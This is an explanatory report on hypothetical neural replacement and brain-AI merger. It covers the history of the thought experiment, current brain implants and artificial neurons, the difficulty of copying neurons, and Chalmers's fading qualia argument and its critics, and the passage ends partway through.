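# Replacing neurons and merging with AI: consciousness, identity, and who still counts as human

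## What are neural replacement and merging with AI?

Neural replacement is a hypothetical procedure in which artificial devices replace the nerve cells in a living person's brain a few at a time and take over their work. Merging with AI is a looser idea, in which a person's brain and an AI system become so closely and lastingly connected that both take part in the person's thinking. Nobody has done either. Philosophers have discussed neural replacement since about 1980, mostly to test theories of the mind. Since the late 1980s, some roboticists and futurists have also recommended it, or something close to it, as a way for people to keep up with machines more intelligent than they are.

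### What a neuron does, and what a substitute would have to do

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals. Its branches, the dendrites, collect input from other neurons, mostly as chemicals that cross tiny gaps at contact points called synapses. Some inputs push the cell towards firing and others hold it back. When their combined effect crosses a threshold, a brief electrical pulse runs down the cell's output fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of chemicals at the next set of synapses. Abilities such as recognising a face or remembering a name depend on huge numbers of neurons acting on one another.

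*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes how a silicon chip could replace a neuron. Tiny transducers, parts that turn one kind of signal into another, surround the chip and convert incoming electrical and chemical signals to digital form. The chip works out what the old neuron would have done, and other parts convert the result back into electrical and chemical output. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals the old neuron would have sent, so they respond in the same way. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary digital link can replace the chemistry between them.

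To keep "the same inputs and outputs," a replacement has to match the neuron over time, including the ways the neuron would have changed. A neuron's response depends on its recent history as well as its current inputs, and learning changes how strongly it responds at each synapse. A device with a fixed table of responses might match the original neuron for a few hours but fail to match it later, because its responses can't change with learning.

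A perfect set of substitutes would preserve what philosophers call functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. Chalmers specifies such an organisation by giving a number of components, the states each can be in, and rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components. Further rules determine the outputs. The specification leaves out what the components are made of, so a brain and a silicon system could in principle have the same one. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share a functional organisation in fine enough detail and are in corresponding states at the time, so a sleeping twin is not the isomorph of a waking one. A very coarse description, in which the brain is just two hemispheres affecting each other, would determine almost nothing about a person. Chalmers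 asks for enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks the level of neurons probably suffices. If glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, turn out to contribute to what the brain does, they count as components and the surgeon has to replace them too.

In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff makes a similar argument about a whole chunk of brain. Zuboff imagines replacing it with a gadget of wires and transistors that keeps exactly the causal relations the chunk had with everything around it. The person will go on speaking and behaving as before, because the regions that control speech and behaviour get the same effects from the gadget. This follows almost trivially from the stipulation, so it needs no experiment. Zuboff says the person will also think as before. That claim is easier to dispute, since someone can accept that speech is unchanged and still doubt that any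 experience lies behind it. Whether engineers could build such a gadget is a separate question.

### Replacement, augmentation, merger and copying

Gradual replacement changes the brain's parts but keeps their functions. If it goes to plan, the person gains no new abilities.

Augmentation adds functions to a brain. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat. Özkural (2018) replies in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* that the obstacle is mostly technological, because a surgeon might one day grow a bat-style sonar module inside a human brain and connect it to sonar equipment in the body. The person would then sense the world in a way that no human ever has. Every original neuron could stay in place, and the new module could itself be living tissue. So augmentation can change a brain's functional organisation while leaving its material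 alone, the reverse of replacement.

Merger with an AI system is a special case of augmentation, and a more troubling one, because the AI could do some of the person's deciding. The sonar module supplies information, and the person decides what to make of it. An AI system might propose plans, rank options or finish a line of thought, and it would have dispositions that somebody else trained into it. Proposals for merger usually connect the brain to the AI through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Merger in the sense used here requires a lasting coupling in which the AI takes part in the person's thinking, so an interface alone is not enough. If a paralysed woman moves a cursor by trying to move her hand, for example, the software that translates the attempt carries out her decision without contributing to it.

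These procedures can be combined. Someone might replace a damaged brain region with devices, add memory to it, and later let an AI system use the same connection.

Scan-and-copy is often called mind uploading. In a typical version, technicians freeze a brain, slice it thinly, image the slices, and use the images to build a computer model that runs elsewhere. Replacement, augmentation and merger all start with a working brain and keep it working, so at each moment there is one obvious candidate for being the patient. Scan-and-copy breaks that continuity and also permits duplicates. The same record could run on two computers at once, and if the scan didn't destroy the brain, the original person could live alongside the copy.

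### Where the idea came from

The thought experiment grew out of a dispute about whether computers can understand anything. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is never enough for a mind, even if the program simulates every neural firing in a brain, because the simulation leaves out the brain's causal power to produce mental states. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary in the same journal, imagined chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, you would keep talking exactly as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn found this astonishing and took it to count against Searle. His argument was about meaning, whether words still refer to things, and did not address felt experience.

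Chalmers lists a commentary by Steven Savitt, published in the journal in 1982, among the other early versions. Cuda's *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985) then told a full story about a man called Fred and focused on consciousness. A series of operations replaces Fred's neurons with homunculi, imaginary little people who use tiny devices to do by hand what the cells did. This case is harder to accept than one with chips, since few readers will feel that a crowd of little people could make up a mind. If Fred stays conscious anyway, what a mind is made of matters very little to whether it is conscious.

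Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought the idea to readers beyond the philosophy journals with his book *Mind Children* (1988). In the scenario, which he also describes in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, a robot surgeon opens the anaesthetised skull of a fully conscious patient. Beside the table is a computer powerful enough to run a human mind but with no program to run. According to the summary in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (Strout, 1994), sensors on the surgeon's fingertips monitor the exposed cells until the computer can simulate them. The surgeon then removes those cells, connects the remaining tissue to the simulation, and repeats the process layer by layer until the head is empty. Strout found the complications mind-boggling. A reviewer of *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books noted that the patient can press a button to switch briefly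 to the simulation and compare it with the original tissue.

Moravec let readers treat the operation as a thought experiment, but he considered it a real and highly desirable prospect. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) explains that a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it "staring stupidly" at superintelligent machines whose discoveries they could follow only in baby-talk. He thought genetic engineering would not be enough, because even improved humans would still have brains made of protein and slow neurons. So from the start, the popular version of the idea included a wish to join the machines in order to keep up with them.

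Moravec's operation also differs from Chalmers's in where it leaves the mind, which matters for questions of identity. Chalmers's chips stay in the head and keep driving the same body, while Moravec's patient ends up running on a computer next to the table, with an empty skull. Moravec's operation is gradual and the patient stays awake, as in replacement, but the mind changes location, as in scan-and-copy. In this report, "gradual replacement" means that the devices stay in the head.

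### Mara

One imaginary case makes the arguments easier to compare. Mara is a healthy woman whose neurons are all replaced over ten years, at a constant rate and evenly across the brain. She works, sleeps and sees her family as usual throughout. Each device meets the standard above, so nothing in her behaviour shows how far the process has gone. She gains no new abilities, and no AI system is involved.

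The human brain has an estimated 86 billion neurons. Replacing all of Mara's over ten years means swapping about 272 neurons for devices every second, or roughly 23.5 million a day.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. It comes from a 2009 study that counted the neurons in the brains of four men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated from that sample a 95% confidence interval for the average of 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find used the same method on five elderly women and gave 61 to 73 billion. He concludes that nobody knows the number. Roberto Lent, whose own group produced the lower count, still defended the familiar figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). For Mara, the whole disputed range of 61 to 99 billion means between 193 and 314 replacements a second, and no argument about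 her depends on the exact rate. Including glia would make a larger difference. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, puts the brain's non-neuronal cells at 84 billion, so replacing those too would roughly double the rate, to about 540 a second.

Three stages of the process will serve as fixed points.

- **1% replaced**, after about five weeks. Mara has 860 million devices in her head. That sounds like a lot, but the same review cites a study that found a loss of about 10% of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, with age. (Other studies found no such loss.)
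- **50% replaced**, after five years. There are 43 billion devices and 43 billion living neurons. Because the devices are scattered evenly, no region is "the artificial part". If the scattering is random, about half of all the connections in her brain now run between a neuron and a device, a quarter between two neurons and a quarter between two devices.
- **100% replaced**, after ten years. No living neurons remain, every connection can be digital, and the rest of her body is as biological as it ever was.

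### Three questions, and a rule that depends on one of them

People who hear about Mara tend to ask whether she "survives", which combines three separate questions. Is she conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be her? Is she the same person who signed the consent form ten years earlier? Is she human?

These questions can have different answers, even in ordinary cases. A patient under general anaesthesia may have no experience at all, but she is still human and still the same person. A dog is conscious but not human. Readers of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* have little trouble accepting that a man who wakes up as an insect is still Gregor Samsa, so it seems possible to remain the same person without remaining human. If Mara's head contained a conscious mind at the end of the ten years, but the old Mara had ceased to exist around year six, the answer to the first question would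 be yes and to the second no.

Each question also calls for a different kind of evidence. Whether Mara is conscious depends on what produces experience, and Chalmers, for one, argues that hers would not change at all. Whether she is the same person depends on what links someone at one time to someone at another, which may be memory and character or the continued life of a body. Whether she is human depends on what the word means, and biologists, lawyers and ordinary speakers use it for different purposes, none of them having had to account for a case like hers.

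The third question becomes urgent if powerful AI systems follow a human-priority rule, meaning a rule or value that gives human interests more weight than those of other minds. The rule might be absolute, so that no gain to any other mind could outweigh a loss to a human, or it might give human interests only some extra weight. One argument for such a rule is that digital minds could have far greater capacities for well-being than people have, a possibility raised in Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. An AI that weighed all interests equally might then serve humans last.

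The rule protects those to whom the word "human" applies. Mara is not covered just because she is conscious, or because she is the same person as a woman the rule once covered. Suppose an AI system that allocates hospital treatment counts each human's interests in full and every other mind's at a tenth (the numbers are invented). Only one treatment is available. Without it, Mara will lose five years of life, and her neighbour, whose brain is entirely biological, will lose one. If Mara counts as human, the AI compares five years with one and treats her. If she does not, it compares half a year with one year and treats the neighbour, although Mara's illness, experience and memories are the same in both cases.

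## Can devices replace neurons or join brains to AI?

No surgeon could begin Mara's operation today. As of late 2026 nobody has built a device that does everything a single neuron does, and Mara would need 272 of them a second. Some artificial parts each do a fraction of certain cells' work. Implants that read brain signals can give paralysed people back a voice, but only around a hundred people have had one. Implants that stimulate brain tissue are older and far more common.

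### Implants that read the brain

Most implanted interfaces record from the motor cortex, the region that commands the muscles. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons there still fire, and nearby electrodes pick up the activity. A program called a decoder learns from practice sessions which patterns go with which attempted movements, then turns new patterns into cursor movements or letters. Will Biederman, who developed the chip in Neuralink's first implants and now runs a rival company, estimates that "around one hundred" people have an implanted interface (quoted in Constantin 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*).

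Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, accounts for perhaps a third of them. In November 2026 it reported more than 30 participants and announced that the US regulator, the FDA, had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can sell a device (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). A robot inserts flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the cortex. If each electrode followed one neuron, the implant would cover about one in 84 million of the brain's neurons.

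Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed, accuracy and the number of available targets. Picking the right square out of 256 once a second is roughly 8 bits per second. An able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a dossier based on the company's announcements, lists several participants in that range and one who passed 10 in his first week. Participants who imagined moving ten fingers to choose letters typed up to 40 words a minute. The company aims for 140, the speed of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). All these figures come from Neuralink, and the participants' results are those of its best performers. In its first volunteer, Noland Arbaugh, several electrode threads slipped out of the brain within weeks, and he lost control of the cursor until engineers changed the decoder.

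The best long-term evidence comes from an academic trial. In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays with a total of 256 electrodes in the brain of Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The decoder turns his attempts to speak into text, and a synthetic copy of his old voice reads it out. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and averaged 56 words a minute, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026). In controlled tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got over 99% of words right. Daily use went less smoothly. UC Davis reports that Harrell rated 92% of sentences accurate or mostly correct, but NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) gives 79%, plus another 13% that he corrected himself. These add up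 to 92%, so the UC Davis figure probably includes the sentences he corrected.

Other groups have results from one or two people. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a typing system on which one participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. A language model cleans up the decoded letters before they appear. AI therefore already helps turn some patients' attempts to type into words on the screen, but it only guesses what the person meant to type and doesn't propose anything of its own. In June 2026, Paradromics placed its first implant, which has more than 400 electrodes, in a 68-year-old woman who can barely speak. According to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant*, she has since talked with her grandchildren by phone, and the system also worked when she only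 imagined speaking.

Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, reaches the brain without opening the skull. Doctors pass the mesh tube up the jugular vein and leave it in a blood vessel over the motor cortex. Its 16 electrodes pick up the blended activity of many neurons, which makes the connection slower. Oxley and colleagues (2021) reported that the first two users, who steered the cursor with an eye tracker and clicked with the implant, typed about 14 and 20 correct characters a minute, or three to four words. In a year-long trial with six participants, none had a serious device-related problem in the brain or blood vessels (Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*). Ten people received this first version. Trials of a wireless successor with fewer electrodes began in spring 2026, but Synchron has since paused them because of a fault in the cable that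 carries signals out of the implant (Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral*, 2026, drawing on Wired). The company denies any safety problem.

### Implants that also write

In these trials, the Neuralink, Synchron, Paradromics and university implants only record brain activity. Implants that stimulate the brain are older, and one kind is common. Surgeons have long treated Parkinson's disease with electrodes that deliver electrical pulses deep in the brain at a fixed rate. Few devices both record and stimulate.

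One is the Brain Interchange, made by the German company CorTec. It continuously records and interprets brain activity, and responds with electrical stimulation meant to help the brain reorganise after a stroke. A team in Seattle implanted the second one in February 2026, about six months after the first (Ta Nea's *Εμφύτευμα τσιπ στον εγκέφαλο* (2026)). By June one patient had also controlled a computer by thought through the same electrodes that deliver the therapy. CorTec's chief executive said he knew of no earlier case of one implant providing both therapy and computer control (Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (2026)).

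Flesher and colleagues (2021) tested whether sending touch signals into the brain helps a person control a robotic arm. Their participant, a paralysed man, moved the arm by thought, and in some sessions stimulation of his touch cortex let him feel when the robot hand made contact. With this feedback, his median time for grasping and moving an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The stimulation conveyed only roughly how hard the hand was pressing and where. No implant so far comes close to merging a brain with AI. A pulse from an electrode excites many of the cells and fibres around it, so nobody can yet send a chosen signal to a chosen neuron across a large part of the brain, let alone insert an idea.

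### Reading and writing through the skull

Merge Labs wants a much wider connection to the brain without putting electrodes in it. The company came out of stealth in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from investors including OpenAI. Its founders include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Caltech researcher Mikhail Shapiro, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who had started the non-profit Forest Neurotech. According to Observer, Merge plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to send and receive information with ultrasound. It says it aims to combine biological intelligence with AI, and Altman and Musk both link that goal to hopes of keeping people relevant beside powerful machines. Merge thinks of the project "in decades rather than years".

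Ultrasound can detect brain activity because blood flow increases around active neurons. Sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells, and the echoes show where the flow has changed. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the method. The method resolves details of about 100 micrometres, a patch of cortex that holds a few dozen neurons. But blood flow responds one to two seconds after neurons fire, while a neuron's pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. Better sensors won't remove that delay, because it arises in the blood vessels. Systems that both read and stimulate the brain with ultrasound remain at the proof-of-concept stage.

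That may be why Merge talks about molecules. The company has published no details, but Shapiro's laboratory is known for work on gas vesicles, tiny air-filled protein shells that reflect ultrasound. If engineers could get neurons to make shells whose echo changed when the cell fired, they could detect the firing directly instead of inferring it from changes in the blood. Patients would then need something like gene therapy, even "without surgery".

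The skull is also a problem because it distorts sound. Merge is expected to place hardware beneath it, according to Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026). Forest's team had earlier detected hearing-related signals in patients with brain injuries, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Biederman's new company, Bridge Neurotech, plans a wearable device and is enrolling its first volunteers, healthy adults and people with a plastic plate in place of part of the skull. Another start-up published a detailed 3D image of a living person's brain vessels, taken through intact bone, in Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). Nobody has yet decoded a thought from an image like this.

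### Parts that stand in for cells

Interfaces leave existing neurons in place. The closest thing to replacement in patients is an implant for people whose light-sensing retinal cells have died but whose other retinal cells survive. Holz and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of a 2-millimetre chip placed under the retina. Glasses with a camera project the scene onto the chip in infrared light, and its 378 pixels turn that light into current for the surviving cells. Of 32 people assessed after a year, 26 had clearly improved at reading an eye chart. Light-sensing cells are a favourable case, though, because they sit at the edge of the network, respond to light, and leave the rest of the processing to surviving neurons. By contrast, a neuron in the cortex takes its input from thousands of other neurons.

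Other devices reach deeper into the brain, to the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories. Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for diagnosis. They recorded from CA3 and CA1, two areas that process a memory in sequence, and fitted a mathematical model that predicted the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3. Then, while a patient looked at an image to be remembered, they delivered the predicted pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses. Short-term memory on the task improved by 37%, and performance on a later recognition test improved by 35%. Roeder and colleagues (2024), who tested stimulation patterns for particular categories of image, had more mixed results. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with almost two improvements for every decline.

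The patients' own cells stayed in place and did the remembering, while the device strengthened a pattern those cells were already producing. Calling it an artificial hippocampus, as people sometimes do, is therefore too generous. As with Mara's devices, the engineers copied an input-output relation without needing to know what the signals meant.

Some laboratories have built devices that imitate a single neuron. Abu-Hassan and colleagues (2019) recorded how neurons from the hippocampus and from the brain's breathing circuit responded to injected currents, then tuned analogue chips until they responded almost identically. The chips reproduced the electrical behaviour at a single point in the cell and had no synapses. *A chemically mediated artificial neuron* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a device that detects dopamine, a chemical many neurons use for signalling, and releases dopamine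 from a heated gel when its electronics fire. It exchanged signals in both directions with living rat cells in a dish. Fu and colleagues (2025) used bacterial protein wires to make a device that matched the voltage of a natural pulse, about a tenth of a volt, so it could process signals from living cells directly. Each device copied a different part of a neuron's work. Nobody has combined these functions in one cell-sized device with thousands of inputs and kept it working in a brain for years.

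### New living tissue

Another approach uses cells instead of devices. The biologist Jean Hébert proposes replacing an ageing cortex bit by bit with young tissue, slowly enough for the remaining parts to take over the functions of the removed parts. In 2024 he joined ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, which has since started a programme to repair damaged cortex with grafts.

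Most of the evidence comes from mice. Quezada and colleagues (2023), a team that included Hébert, removed small pieces of adult mouse cortex and filled the holes with cells from mouse embryos. Blood vessels grew into the grafts within a week. Within a month the new neurons were electrically active, and they sent fibres to appropriate brain areas and responded to things the animal saw. In people, Tabar and colleagues (2025) gave 12 Parkinson's patients dopamine-producing neurons grown from stem cells, and brain scans over 18 months indicated that the grafts had survived. Supplying missing dopamine requires much less precision than rebuilding a circuit that stores a skill.

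Neuralink received a US patent in November 2026 on a brain interface made of lab-grown neurons, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would place the neurons on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would stimulate them. The patent is not evidence that the device works.

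A transplanted neuron can do a neuron's job, including the chemistry and learning that chips lack, but it starts without the connections and synaptic strengths of the cell it replaces. If Hébert's plan worked, the patient would have to relearn whatever the old tissue held or shift it elsewhere. Mara's devices are meant to take over each cell's exact role, so that nothing needs relearning, but current devices can copy only a little of what the old tissue held and have few of a neuron's abilities.

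### Why one neuron is so hard to copy

A neuron does more than add up its inputs and fire above a threshold, partly because of its dendrites. Inputs that arrive close together on one dendritic branch can set off a local electrical event there, so a signal's effect depends on where it lands and which nearby inputs are active.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tested how large an artificial neural network must be to reproduce the firing of one neuron. They fed random input to the many synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, recorded when it fired, and trained networks to predict the firing to the millisecond. Doing this well took between five and eight layers. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units, or about 900 units for a single cell. Most of the difficulty came from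 the NMDA receptor, which lets inputs on the same branch amplify one another. Without it, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Later work has moved the estimate both ways. Spieler and colleagues (2023) suspected that the network was large because its design suited the task badly. They built a model with slowly fading internal memories, a little like those of a real cell, and matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the earlier network. Aizenbud and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to simulated human neurons and found them significantly more complex than a rat's, largely because their dendrites are bigger and more branched. If 10,000 numbers were enough for each of 86 billion neurons, a whole brain would take about 860 trillion, which is very large but does not suggest that the task is impossible.

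The estimate covers only firing, and only in a simulated cell that never changes. Real neurons strengthen and weaken synapses over minutes, grow and remove them over days, and switch genes on and off in response to activity. They release chemicals that drift past the synapse and alter the behaviour of many nearby cells. One of these chemicals, the gas nitric oxide, passes straight through cell membranes. Neurons also affect each other through electric fields. Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) applied weak fields, about as strong as those the brain produces, to slices of rat cortex and found that they shifted the timing of the neurons' pulses even without synaptic contact. A substitute would have to sense such fields and generate the right ones in return.

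### Could any non-living part do the whole job?

Some philosophers and scientists think the list would keep growing until only a living cell could satisfy it. Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) uses functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do, to argue against the idea of silicon neurons, because what a part does limits what it can be made of. Many materials could perform a neuron's functions if those functions are described loosely, but very little besides a neuron could perform them in the detail neuroscience can now describe, which includes the diffusion of gases. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), adds that the molecules of a living cell work in water while being constantly and randomly jostled, and that computers have nothing similar at that scale.

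In *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth notes that some neurons seem to fire partly to help clear metabolic waste from the brain. Seth argues that a perfect silicon replacement would need its own metabolism, and that silicon is unsuited to one. On a less demanding reading, a chip makes no metabolic waste, so it only has to help clear waste from the living cells around it. A fully replaced brain would have none to clear. The burden would then be heaviest partway through Mara's decade, when devices and cells share the same fluid.

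Parra (2025), in *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a replacement device must be fast as well as accurate. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds to do it is useless. Electromagnetic fields act almost instantly across the brain, he argues, and a device that had to compute their effects in full detail would fall behind, in the extreme case by more than the age of the universe. In his view, such a device could not do everything the fields do, just as only a laser can do everything a laser beam does.

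This objection is stronger against gradual replacement than against a simulation running by itself. A simulated brain can run slowly as long as its events keep their order and relative timing, whereas a device in Mara's head has to keep pace with the living neurons around it. But the extreme case arises only if the finest physical detail affects those neurons, which the essay doesn't establish. Neurons work in milliseconds and electronics in billionths of a second, which leaves a lot of room for approximation. Mitchell Porter, a commenter on the essay who is sympathetic to quantum theories of mind, made the related point that extra processes inside a neuron may only mean that the emulation has to be finer-grained. Parra answered that if consciousness is itself a kind of physical substance, no emulation that leaves out the finer levels could have it. That may be true, but it is a claim about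 what experience is made of and doesn't bear on whether a device could do a neuron's work.

A shorter reply from Chalmers's defenders is that his principle is conditional. Under it, two systems have the same kind of experience *if* they share a fine-grained functional organisation. Showing that nobody can build a silicon isomorph would not refute the principle, just as showing that no perfect sphere exists would not refute the geometry of spheres. The reply works, but if the objectors are right about the engineering, the principle never applies to an actual chip, and nobody could use it to reassure a real patient.

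How hard it is to replace a neuron depends on how exactly the device must match it. Living neurons are noisy, and the same cell given the same input twice will often respond differently. A device whose errors stayed within that ordinary variation would disturb the brain no more than the cell itself did, provided the errors didn't all lean the same way across billions of devices. Objectors therefore need to identify a function that matters to the rest of the brain and that no artificial part could perform even to within the brain's own noise. Showing that neurons do many things is not enough. Waste clearance and electric fields are candidates, but no one has yet measured how large an error the brain can tolerate in either.

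## Does consciousness survive if neurons are replaced one by one?

If Mara's devices match her neurons to within the brain's own noise, she will describe sunsets and headaches as she would have with her old brain. She would do so whether or not she was still conscious, so her answers alone can't show whether she is.

Chalmers thinks her experience would not change, because any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. It would be false if a system with the same organisation could lack qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. It would also be false if the system could have different qualia, and see blue where the original sees red while still calling the colour "red".

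For a long time the two sides mostly traded intuitions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to carry out a brain's functions, and Searle imagined a system of water pipes doing the same. Both found it absurd that such a thing would be conscious. Chalmers answers that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion cells should produce experience, and yet they do. He used gradual replacement to get past this deadlock, asking what happens to a person on the way to becoming a machine as well as what the machine at the end is like.

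### The fading qualia argument

Chalmers published the argument in 1995 and again in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). It is a reductio, in which he assumes the opposite of what he wants to show and derives consequences that are hard to believe.

1. Assume that a conscious person could have a silicon functional isomorph with no experience at all. Chalmers calls this isomorph Robot.
2. Imagine a series of cases leading from the person to Robot. In each case a chip has replaced one more neuron, and the functional organisation stays the same, so everyone in the series talks and behaves alike.
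3. The person is conscious and Robot is not, so experience has to disappear somewhere in the series. Either it vanishes at a single step or it fades over many steps.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish at a single step.
5. It is very unlikely to fade, because someone in the middle of the series would then be badly mistaken about their own experience while thinking perfectly clearly.
6. The assumption in step 1 is therefore probably false, and Robot is conscious.

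Mogensen rejects the choice in step 3 because he thinks it may be unsettled whether someone partway through the replacement is conscious. Most other critics accept the choice and attack step 5, though some have challenged step 4.

If experience vanished at a single step, one neuron in Mara's head would make the difference between full consciousness and none. A surgeon who found it could switch Mara's experience on and off by swapping the neuron and its device back and forth. Chalmers points out that any such point would be arbitrary. The neuron's own parts could also be replaced one by one, until a few molecules made the difference. The laws that connect brains with experience would then contain a sudden jump, and no known fundamental law does. Small causes can have large effects, as when a pebble starts an avalanche, but those effects build up through intermediate stages. For consciousness,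 the intermediate stages would be faded experiences, which is the other possibility in step 3.

The philosophers Sebastián and Martínez defended the sudden loss in 2024 with an example from the mathematics of tipping points. Suppose the vividness of a person's experience, H, changes over time according to dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵, where L rises and falls with the number of active neurons. Vividness can settle only where the right-hand side is zero. At L = 0 it can settle at 1, and as L falls to −0.25 that level drops to about 0.71. Below −0.25 the only level left is zero, so losing one more neuron could make vividness fall to zero. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think experience obeys such an equation, and that H still passes through every value on its way to zero. The example also has the problem described in step 5, because experience loses almost a third of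 its vividness between L = 0 and the tipping point without the person noticing.

Mogensen is more sympathetic to the idea of consciousness blinking on and off. Some neuroscientists think ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames, with gaps that people would not notice because they are not conscious during them. A flickering experience may therefore be less absurd than it sounds, although the arbitrary jump at one neuron remains.

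Chalmers's case against fading rests on an imagined man, Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. The person at the start of the series sees bright red and yellow shirts, hears a shouting crowd and has a throbbing headache. Joe sees pale pink and murky brown, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But because his functional organisation is the same, he praises the vivid reds, says he can tell many shades apart, and complains about the noise and his head. On a functional account, a belief is a state that plays a certain role in reasoning and action, and Joe's state plays the role of believing that he sees bright red. He therefore sincerely believes something false and can never discover the mistake. If Mara's experience fades, she will be in Joe's position around year five.

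When people fall asleep, their experience fades, but so do their abilities, and a drowsy person doesn't go on believing that she is wide awake. A dog sees fewer colours than a person and is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe, by contrast, can sort the finest shades of red perfectly while experiencing hardly any of the differences between them. Chalmers thinks this split between consciousness and thought would be very odd, and that nothing we know about either gives us reason to expect it.

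Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, doubts that seeing pale pink is a good example of faded consciousness. Seeing pink is a different experience from seeing red, but it is not obviously less experience. He thinks half-present consciousness may be impossible to imagine. Chalmers can drop the pink example, though, as long as Joe's experience is much poorer than Joe says it is.

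Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Proof is rarely available in this area, since nobody can strictly prove that anyone else is conscious. He compares the scenario to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which quantum mechanics seems to leave a cat both alive and dead. The thought experiment doesn't refute any interpretation of quantum mechanics, but every interpretation has to account for it, and some accounts are easier to believe than others. An opponent can still insist that silicon has no experience, but must then accept either Joe's case or the sudden jump.

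Chalmers grants that an unconscious Robot is conceivable, and argues only that the laws of nature rule one out in our world. He doesn't claim that experience is nothing more than function, so dualists, who think experience is something over and above the physical, can accept his principle too. The argument also applies to replacements other than chips. Tiny people could replace the neurons, as in Cuda's story about Fred, and then take over each other's jobs until one of them did all the work with marks on paper. By the same reasoning, the whole system would be conscious, although the worker would not share its experience. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to re-examine step 5.

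### Going blind and saying you can see

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle asks you to imagine that your experience shrinks as silicon chips replace your neurons. The doctors hold up something red and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say "I see a red object in front of me", entirely out of your control. Eventually your experience shrinks to nothing, and nobody else can tell.

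Unlike Joe, who is wrong about his experience, Searle's patient knows exactly what is happening to her but can't say so. If this were possible, experience could fade without anyone making Joe's mistake, which Chalmers finds so implausible.

Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the patient's head for these new thoughts to occur. Her amazement and her wish to cry out must correspond to something in her brain. The remaining neurons are firing just as they would have before the operation, when they helped support thoughts about basketball. Searle can't attribute the new thoughts to the chips, because he doubts that chips have any. So her panic would have to occur without any corresponding activity in her brain. Alex Popescu, a commenter on Schwitzgebel's blog, thinks some sceptics should accept this, because anyone who takes experience to be non-physical ought to say the same of the beliefs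 people form about it. Searle can't accept it, because he holds that brains produce mental states through their physical causal powers.

Searle also considers a patient who slowly becomes paralysed as the chips go in. That might well happen with poor chips, but the principle covers only perfect ones. With perfect chips, Mara need not fear losing control of her voice while still conscious. If her experience does fade, neither she nor anyone else will notice.

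### A switch between two circuits

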